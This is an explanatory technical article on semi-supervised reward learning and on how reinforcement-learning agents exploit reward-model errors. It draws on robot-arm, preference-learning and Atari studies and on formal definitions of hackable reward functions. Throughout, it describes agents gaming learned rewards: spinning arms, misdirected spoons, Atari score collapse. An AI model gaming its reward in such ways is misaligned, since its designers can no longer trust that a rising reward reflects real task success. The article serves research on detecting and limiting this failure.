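# Semi-supervised reward learning and the exploitation of reward-model errors

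## Learning a reward function from few annotations and much unlabelled experience

Semi-supervised reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a language model, on a task that has no written scoring rule. People score a small amount of recorded behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns from those scores to predict the scores of unscored behaviour. The agent then trains on these predictions using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The methods are called semi-supervised because they use a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their characteristic failure is exploitation, which many researchers call reward hacking. The agent finds behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so the predicted reward rises even though the agent isn't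 doing the task.

### States, actions, policies and returns

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) uses a simulated task in which a robot arm must grasp and lift a banana-shaped object from a tray of four randomly placed objects. The task is divided into short time steps. At each step, the scene is in some state s, which includes the joint angles, the object positions and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action a, here a motor command, and the scene moves to a new state. The policy π is the rule that maps states to actions, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

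After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number. In the banana task the reward depends on the distance between the gripper and the banana and on the banana's height above the tray. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount on later steps:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The standard mathematical model of such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the rule for how one state leads to the next, and the reward function.

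Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the learner draws repeatedly. The buffer fills as a by-product of training, so it is a natural source of states that the agent has visited but nobody has scored. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from stored experience alone.

### The formal setting

A simulator can compute the banana's height at every instant, but a camera above a real workbench supplies only pixels, and a person has to judge from them whether the banana is in the air. The true reward r(s), the score that reflects what the designers want, is then known for only a few states.

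Xu and Denil wrote the problem down with two sets of data. The annotated set holds n states with their rewards:

D = {(s₁, r₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ)}.

The unlabelled set U = {u₁, …, uₘ} holds states alone, typically far more of them. The reward model r̂ is a function from states to numbers, and fitting it means choosing the network's parameters to make the total error on D small:

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(r̂(sᵢ), rᵢ),

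where ℓ measures the gap between prediction and annotation, for instance the squared difference. The policy then trains as usual, except that r̂(s) takes the place of r(s). The reward it receives in this way is a pseudo-reward. If the designers have access to the true reward at all, they keep it back for evaluation.

The formula for fitting r̂ uses no unlabelled states, so a method that relies on it alone is plain supervised reward learning, and its predictions are supported by data only near the states in D. Semi-supervised methods differ mainly in how they use U.

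### Why annotations are scarce and experience is plentiful

Reinforcement learning had most of its early successes in settings that supply a reward, such as video games with a score. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* that such settings are unusual. A robot's reward may depend on the position of every object around it, and a dialogue system's reward on whether the user is happy. Engineers can measure these things in an instrumented laboratory or with a teacher present, but not everywhere the system will later run.

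A person can judge how well an agent is doing, but this takes time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, note that deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score every step. Their contractors compared pairs of short clips, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair and between 30 minutes and 5 hours in all. This provided feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

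Recording robot experience takes much less human time than annotating it. For *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind stored everything their robots did, including poor attempts, whether a person, a random script or a trained policy was in control. They gathered over 400 hours of video. One part of the store, in which the arm handles three coloured objects, contains 37,900 episodes, 7 million timesteps and 193 hours. Their annotation tool lets one person score hundreds of frames a minute, but even at 500 a minute, scoring this part once for one task would take that person about 230 hours. The same recordings can be used for any number of tasks, but each task needs its own scores, because a frame that deserves full marks for lifting the green object may deserve few for stacking it on the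 red one.

The proportions are similar in simulation. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks and set half aside for reward learning. Between 181 and 371 episodes had a success label, and only 16 to 47 had annotations in the experiments with frame-by-frame rewards. The labels, like those in Xu and Denil, came from the simulator's true reward rather than from people, so they were free of human error, whereas real annotations are usually noisy as well as scarce.

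### Kinds of annotation

The most detailed annotation is a value for each timestep. In Cabi and colleagues' reward sketching, the annotator scrubs through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that tracks progress towards the goal. For the banana, the curve would rise as the gripper approaches and reach 1 once the fruit is off the tray. Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others but often disagreed about the overall scale, so the team trained its reward model to rank frames rather than reproduce the drawn values. Sketching works well for tasks with visible progress but poorly for walking, because the motion is cyclic and no frame is plainly further along than the last.

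A success label for a whole episode takes far less work but provides far less information. Konyushkova and colleagues explain that it shows at least one timestep deserves a positive reward but not which one, in episodes that can run to 400 steps. Recent work tries to automate this kind of judgement. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluates 22 vision-language models, which process images and text together, as general-purpose tools for rating how much progress a robot had made on its task by the end of an episode.

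A demonstration is an episode in which a person, or a policy that has already mastered the task, performs it. Many methods treat it simply as an episode with a success label, although Cabi and colleagues found that around 15% of their human demonstrations had failed by the end of the episode. Other methods learn from demonstrations without needing reward values. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice. Neither is much use where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a robot whose body is very unlike a human one.

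Such cases are the main argument for preferences. The annotator watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better. To turn these choices into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

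P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

Suppose the reward model gives a clip of the arm raising the banana a total of 3 and a clip of the arm nudging it a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and about 2.13 if they pick the second. In the second case, fitting pushes the two totals closer together or reverses their order. For a tie, the loss gives each clip half the weight, and pairs that the annotator cannot compare are left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 0.95 however far apart the totals are.

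The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. Adding a constant to every reward therefore does not change the result when the clips are equally long, so preferences alone cannot determine where zero lies. The team rescaled the predictions to zero mean and constant spread before passing them to the policy. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, adds comparisons between whole trajectories as an extra training signal, so it can learn from failed or mediocre recordings that have no reward labels.

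### Uses of unlabelled experience

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy can train on unlabelled experience once the reward model has scored it. The cases in later sections also use unlabelled data to learn the reward function itself, in four recurring ways.

A reward model's own predictions can become training labels, called pseudo-labels, which are used as if a person had supplied them. Konyushkova and colleagues split their data into halves, trained one model on each, had each model label the half it had not seen, and trained new models on those labels, repeating the process several times. They split the data to stop a model from memorising its own guesses. Pseudo-labelling generally risks reinforcing wrong labels. Majority voting, for example, rewards a language model for the answer it gives most often to a question without a known solution. *TraPO* (2025) argues that this fails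 wherever the most common answer is wrong, and that some questions with verified answers are needed to anchor the reward.

Rules can also supply labels. The crudest rule gives reward 0 to every unlabelled timestep, which mislabels every success in the unlabelled set. Another gives each demonstration reward 0 up to some time t₀ and 1 afterwards, assuming that success comes late. *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies a finer version of this idea to videos from 24 sources. It samples 11 frames from each successful episode and treats each later frame as showing more progress. This requires no frame annotations, but someone must still have selected recordings in which the task succeeds.

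Unlabelled states can also help identify where a reward model is unreliable. Xu and Denil use annotated states and the agent's own experience to train a second network to recognise states on which the reward model is reliable, and they withhold the predicted reward in all other states.

Finally, unlabelled experience can be used to choose what people should annotate next. Cabi and colleagues sent annotators the episodes in which a policy had visibly exploited the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Both methods need a person available to annotate while the policy trains, unlike the other uses of unlabelled experience.

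### Origins

Researchers were mixing the two kinds of data before the idea reached deep reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Audiffren, Valko and colleagues presented in 2015, combined expert demonstrations with trajectories of unknown quality. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, proposed "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", the version that shaped later work on AI safety. It drew on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, a co-author. In this setting, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The visible fraction may be random, or the agent may request the rewards it would learn most from. The baseline is an agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes, which will generally learn very slowly.

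The proposal had a safety motive. Thorough human evaluation of a cleaning robot's work is too laborious to repeat for every training example, so designers use easily measured signals such as visible dirt, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug. With occasional access to the thorough evaluation, the agent could learn when the simpler signals are valid. One approach was to learn a model of the reward. Another was to use unlabelled episodes to improve the agent's model of how its environment behaves, which requires no guess about the missing rewards.

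Finn and colleagues instead studied an agent that can measure its reward in some environments but not in others, though all come from the same distribution and share one reward function. A self-driving car, for example, might have rewards on closed courses but not on city streets. Their method first trains a policy where the reward is available and records its trajectories. A second policy then practises in the environments without reward, while a reward model learns to score the recorded trajectories above the second policy's attempts. Updates to the second policy and the reward model alternate. The method assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula but normalised over all trajectories instead of two.

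They compared this with "reward regression", which fits a reward model to the measured rewards and trains a policy on its predictions in the new environments. The success rates below come from simulated tasks. The "oracle" had the true reward everywhere.

| Task | Policy trained only where reward is available | Reward regression | Finn and colleagues' method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
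| Reaching with a two-link arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In two of the three tasks, extra practice on a regressed reward left the policy worse than no extra practice. The reward model probably did not cause most of the loss on the obstacle task, because the oracle did badly there too. Finn and colleagues suggest that the true reward for that task gives too little guidance along the way. The reaching task is better evidence that a reward model fitted in one set of conditions can make a policy worse when used in another.

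Xu and Denil gave the name "semi-supervised reward learning" to the narrower problem defined formally above. In the 2016 proposals, a method is judged by the policy it produces and may or may not learn a reward function. In the 2019 formulation, the goal is to learn a reward function from a fixed set of annotations, and almost any policy-learning algorithm can then train on it. The unlabelled states come from the agent's own replay buffer, so their mix changes during training. Early on, the buffer holds mostly aimless movement. Later, it fills with behaviour that the learned reward function scores highly, whether correctly or not.

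## Why policy optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A policy in training tends to find behaviours that the reward model overrates, for two reasons. Choosing the highest of many predicted rewards favours predictions with large positive errors. Training also takes the policy into states that nobody annotated, where the errors can be far larger than any the designers measured.

### Selection favours overestimates

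Even if a reward model is unbiased, with errors as likely to be negative as positive, the behaviour it scores highest will usually be overrated, because a positive error makes a behaviour more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

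The gap between the best-looking option's estimated and true value grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a textbook case in which every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 3 options is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about 2. A policy search compares far more than 30 behaviours.

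A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) separates the real part of the winner's lead from the illusory part. Let σ be the standard deviation of the predictions, and let κ be the highest value to expect among K draws from a standard normal distribution. Let h² be the share of the predictions' variance that comes from real differences between the options. The winner's prediction then stands σκ above the average, and this lead splits into

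real advantage = h²σκ and overestimate = (1 − h²)σκ.

If the errors are equally large for every behaviour, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward is still the best choice given the predictions, even though its reward is overestimated. Correcting the overestimate means shrinking every prediction towards the average by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. Selection leads to seriously bad choices only when some predictions are much less reliable than others.

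### A worked example

For example, an agent might choose among 1,000 behaviours, 990 of which the annotations cover well. The true rewards of these 990 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's prediction errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 behaviours resemble nothing in the annotated data. Each has a true reward of 0, but the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5.

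For the familiar behaviours, h² is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, and κ is about 3.24. The highest prediction among them is about 3.25, of which 0.03 is error, so that behaviour's true reward is about 3.2. For the unfamiliar behaviours, h² is 0 because they all have the same true reward. There are 10 of them, so κ is about 1.54 and the highest prediction is about 5 × 1.54 = 7.7, but that behaviour's true reward is 0. Over many redraws of all the numbers, an unfamiliar behaviour has the top prediction in about 95% of cases. An agent that always takes the behaviour with the top prediction therefore earns about 0.2 on average, although it could have earned about 3.2.

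The usual test measures error on familiar behaviours, where the mean squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, so it would not reveal the errors on unfamiliar ones. A test set of 100 behaviours drawn at random from all 1,000 would be more informative, but about 35% of such test sets would contain no unfamiliar behaviours.

The harm also depends on how widely the agent searches. In the table below, the agent looks at a random subset of the 1,000 behaviours and picks the one with the highest prediction. The figures are averages over many repetitions.

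| Behaviours compared | Predicted reward of the choice | True reward of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

A modest search raises the true reward because it mostly finds good, familiar behaviours. A wider search almost always includes an unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model overrates, so the true reward falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. Over-optimisation curves for language models have a similar shape.

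Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate according to its uncertainty. In the example, this means multiplying each prediction by its own h². The prediction for the familiar favourite falls by only 1% from 3.25, while the prediction for the unfamiliar one falls from 7.7 to 0, so the agent makes the right choice. But this adjustment requires the designers to know which behaviours are unfamiliar and how large the errors on them are, and a plain reward model outputs only the prediction. Pessimistic reward estimates, covered in a later section, are a rougher version of the same correction.

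### Training moves the policy away from the annotations

The example assumes that some behaviours are unfamiliar, but in practice training the policy produces them. Fitting a reward model weights each state by how often it appears in the annotated set, so an error confined to 1% of the annotated states has little effect on the fit. If the policy later spends all its time in those states, the same error affects every reward it receives. This is distribution shift, caused here by training the policy to maximise predicted reward.

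This can happen even without random noise in the annotations. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove it in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with an example that has unlimited data and no noise. The models they study predict the outcome of a decision, such as whether a refugee will find work in a given city, and play the same role as a reward model.

In their example, the decision is a number t between 0 and 1, such as how far a robot pushes a block towards the edge of a table. The true reward rises linearly to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The data cover all values of t evenly, and the model is a straight line through the origin. If t₀ is 0.99 and the peak reward is 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 = 0.995 and a mean squared error of about 0.003. The line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts a reward of 0.995 but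 the true reward is 0. Moving t₀ closer to 1 makes the squared error as small as one likes, but the optimiser still picks t = 1.

The straight line cannot represent the drop, but Bastani and colleagues show that a more flexible model can also fail. Flexible models need regularisation, a penalty on complex fits that keeps them from memorising noise. Where data are sparse, this penalty pulls predictions towards zero. If the true reward there is strongly negative, a prediction near zero is a large overestimate. In Bastani and colleagues' second example, the model can represent the true reward and has a small error on the original data, but the optimiser still finds a large false gain.

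Training a second model on separate data and using it to check the policy doesn't reliably fix this, because both models can be wrong in the same places. Bastani and colleagues tested such checks on simulated refugee placements, which they built so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard methods still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real placements range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that a gain of that size in a model's own predictions is weak evidence of a real gain, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. One research group has since established gains with a method that needs no outcome model.

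### High test accuracy and failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the same failure in reward models that learn from preferences. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding varying amounts of noise to a competent policy, then used the simulator's true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. A failure would therefore be hard to explain by too little data or missing information.

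They then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the reward model.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
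| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the resulting policy above the competent policy. If the training algorithm had failed to find a good policy, that score would have been lower than the competent policy's, so the optimisation worked and the reward model was wrong. Feeding was the mildest failure, since the robot still succeeded more than half the time.

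The feeding robot also shows the mechanism most clearly. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the remaining distance and the signed difference in position are almost interchangeable as predictors of the preferred trajectory. The reward model relied on the signed difference. This works until the spoon reaches the mouth, but once the spoon passes it, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling. The predicted reward therefore keeps rising, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The test comparisons were unlikely to expose the mistake because their trajectories came from the same source as the training ones.

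In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored folding and spinning above both. Its inputs included joint angles and angular velocities, which have no direct effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs, the policy improved greatly, and its states and actions differed much less from those in the reward model's training data.

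Removing the irrelevant inputs also raised test accuracy slightly, so accuracy gave some information about policy quality. Across the experiments, though, it was only loosely related to how well the policies did. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy still led to bad policies, and in some cases a more accurate model led to a worse policy.

### When a reward function is hackable

These failures raise the question of how closely a reward model must match the true reward before optimising it is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

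J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one, gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because it sometimes misses an improvement but never ranks two plans in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out only if together they matter no more than anything it includes.

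Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The proxy gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second, while the owner's values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result: if the set includes all policies that choose actions with some probability, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies identically. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Small changes in the probabilities can trade one kind of reward for another at almost any rate, so if the two reward functions imply different rates, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly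 optimal under the proxy does not help.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, provided that the policies' visit counts (the discounted frequencies with which they take each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem had left out. It also proves that, on large sets of policies, an imperfect learned model of an environment's behaviour will almost always rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. For these models, a finite set of policies does not give the guarantee of safety that it gives for reward proxies. So an agent that uses unlabelled episodes to learn its environment's dynamics, without guessing the missing rewards, still has a model whose errors it can exploit.

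Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and that designers should restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation. They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one and doesn't account for how likely training is to reach the two policies. It also treats a policy with low predicted and high true reward as equally bad as one with high predicted and low true reward, although optimising the proxy is unlikely to lead to the first kind. The theorem therefore shows that an imperfect reward model offers no absolute safety, but it doesn't show that training on one will lead to exploitation.

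*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a simulated traffic task where the proxy is average speed, autonomous cars maximise it by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving but leaves everyone trying to join it stuck. Whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the base policy. In the worked example above, the agent's choice is worth about as much as a behaviour picked at random, so it looks harmless compared with a random policy but very bad compared with one that already picks good familiar behaviours.

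Neither definition measures how bad the outcome is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set a threshold at the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. Any performance below it is detrimental, but that includes minor harms such as a robot knocking over a vase. They therefore add a second, usually much lower, reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance has dropped from the threshold towards that point. Both policies in a hackable pair could be beneficial by this standard, or both could be disastrous.

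### Errors that do no harm, and errors that stall learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which errors matter for policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. These methods sample outputs from the policy and make the better-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest case Shang and colleagues analyse, each output y has its own adjustable score, which the policy converts into a probability π(y). Training changes this score at the rate

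π(y) × (r̂(y) − V),

where V is the average predicted reward of the policy's current outputs. An output gains ground only if its prediction is above average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it.

Some errors are harmless as a result. If the reward model gives a bad output the wrong score but still rates it below average, training generally makes that output less likely. Errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces also have little effect. In the worked example, the agent could inspect all 1,000 behaviours before choosing, but a policy gradient method starts from what the policy already does and may never try the overrated behaviour.

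That protection weakens as training goes on. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare outputs make little difference over a given length of training if the outputs are rare enough at the start. The required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training. Their proofs are for a simple class of policies with a single input and exact gradients. In a neural network, reinforcing one output also raises the probability of similar ones, so a policy may reach an unfamiliar behaviour through small changes that each increase the predicted reward.

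An error can also do harm without being exploited. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy initially gives the best output a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one 0.1, the average reward is about −0.82. By the formula, the mediocre output's score then grows about 90 times as fast as the best output's, since it is 100 times as common and its advantage is nearly as large. The policy soon produces almost nothing else, and learning stalls because the outputs hardly vary. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

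If a reward model gives a mediocre score to a bad but common output, the policy can get stuck there in the same way, so training can fail even when the reward model ranks the best output highest. Scoring a mediocre output too low can help. In the simulation, when the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the policy moves straight to the best output and reaches a high true reward sooner than it does when trained on the true reward.

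Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding two requirements to each prompt. One reward function gave half a point for each requirement the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easy one with half points, but could learn both with the stricter reward. In some other cases, half points worked and the stricter reward failed.

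### Measuring a reward model by its accuracy

Developers mostly judge language-model reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response highest. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally and depends on the test responses, but a reward model's effect also depends on the policy trained on it. Shang and colleagues therefore devised a variant that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average predicted reward, since training is unlikely to reinforce those responses.

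One study trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked how well each measure of the reward models predicted the improvement. A separate reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. The study's variant of accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely produces did not consistently help. These figures are approximate because the stand-in is itself a learned model with its own errors, but the results were similar with a different stand-in and with a GPT model as judge.

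Accuracy on held-out annotations is still worth measuring, because a reward model that cannot rank familiar behaviour is unlikely to guide a policy well. But high accuracy doesn't show that the model is safe to optimise against, and neither does a rise in predicted reward during training, which happens whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting the model. The trained policy's own behaviour gives better evidence. In the worked example, a single annotation of the chosen behaviour would reveal that its true reward was 0 rather than the predicted 7.7, while thousands more annotations of familiar behaviours would not. Annotating the policy's behaviour requires someone to be available after training has begun, and a frozen reward model cannot learn from the new annotations.

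## Atari agents trained on a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model receives no further annotations or updates while a policy trains on it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran an early test of freezing in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score, which served as the true reward in evaluation. Six of the games were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are much harder to explore, and agents rarely do well in them without demonstrations.

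An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. An annotator compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and the reward model learned from these preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game's score to pick the clip with more points. The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. These comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, and each agent trained for 50 million steps, so more than 99% of its experience had no annotation.

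### The training loop

The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations. It then played the game, and the annotator compared 500 random pairs of clips from this early play. The reward model was trained on those comparisons, and the agent then trained on the demonstrations again, using the rewards the model predicted for them.

The main loop then ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps and trained on the predicted reward while the reward model stayed fixed. The annotator compared random pairs of clips from the new play, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The number of new comparisons per round fell from roughly 50 at the start to roughly 5 at the end.

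The replay buffer held the agent's latest million steps and all the demonstrations, but no rewards. The reward model scored a step each time the agent sampled it for training, so correcting the reward model changed the rewards for old experience as well as new.

### Automatic labels and unlabelled frames

In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues created extra comparisons without asking the annotator. They paired each of the 1,000 clips in the initial 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeled the demonstration clip as better. Each of these 1,000 pseudo-labels was correct only if the demonstration clip really was better.

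These automatic labels improved the results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, training on preferences without the labels did worse than imitation alone. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so the annotator often compares two short clips with no points in either and rates them equal. Automatic labels are never ties, which probably explains part of the benefit.

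In Breakout the automatic labels lowered the score. Strong players knock a hole through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it, where it clears many bricks without returning to the paddle. The demonstrator never did this and averaged only 38 points. The automatic labels therefore favoured clips of mediocre play, none of which showed the best strategy.

The table gives average scores for agents that used the full annotation budget and the automatic labels, and for agents that trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

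| Game | Demonstrator | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

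The demonstrator was also weak at Enduro and Pong, where the automatic labels made no significant difference, so a weak demonstrator doesn't always make the labels harmful. Breakout scores vary a great deal between runs anyway, depending on whether the agent discovers the hole in the wall.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to train the reward model directly on the unlabelled frames. They used a technique that Tarvainen and Valpola published in 2017 for image classification, which keeps a second copy of the network whose parameters are a running average of the first's and trains the first copy to agree with the second on unlabelled inputs. The reward model needed about as many comparisons as before, and training became less stable. The team gave no scores for this attempt and could not tell whether the technique is poorly suited to Atari images or to reward learning in general. One of their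 guesses was that reward doesn't vary smoothly with appearance. In Pong, a few pixels decide whether the paddle meets the ball, so a method that pushes similar images towards similar predictions may lead the model to predict similar rewards for a hit and a miss.

### A new agent on the frozen model

For the main test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though starting with a fully trained reward model should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the training curves show the predicted reward rising while the score collapses.

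The amount of annotation can't explain this, because the frozen reward model had been trained on all the comparisons, while the original agent spent nearly all its training with a reward model that had been trained on fewer.

The timing of the predicted rewards may be part of the cause. In plots by Ibarz and colleagues, predicted reward matched score better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over 25. A model that gives reward slightly too early is still accurate over a long stretch of normal play, but an agent can exploit the error. For example, if the model gave reward when a character neared a key instead of when it picked the key up, the agent could collect reward by approaching and retreating for the rest of the game. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that badly timed rewards of this general kind made some of the games exploitable.

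### The evidence for continued annotation

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, and concluded that annotation during training is effective at preventing it in Atari games. The proposed mechanism is that once an agent spends much of its time on a trick, the trick appears in the clips, the annotator ranks it below legitimate play, and the reward model stops rewarding it. Even at 5 comparisons a round, the annotator sees 10 clips. A trick that fills 30% of the agent's time has about a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of them, while a trick that fills 1% has about a 10% chance. Random sampling is therefore likely to miss exploitation until it has become common.

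This agrees with what happened during joint training, where the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. These drops were temporary because continued annotation corrected the exploitation. Correcting exploitation after it has begun is good enough in a video game, but it may not be good enough where a single bad episode does lasting damage.

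The experiment is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. The curves show one training run per game, so they don't show how often a frozen model leads to collapse. The test also changed two things at once, because it stopped the annotations and replaced the agent. A new agent makes different early mistakes and may reach states the first agent never visited, so the collapse could reflect a reward model that works only for the agent it was trained alongside. Two more runs would separate the effects of these changes, one with the original agent continuing on a frozen model and one with a new agent while annotation continues.

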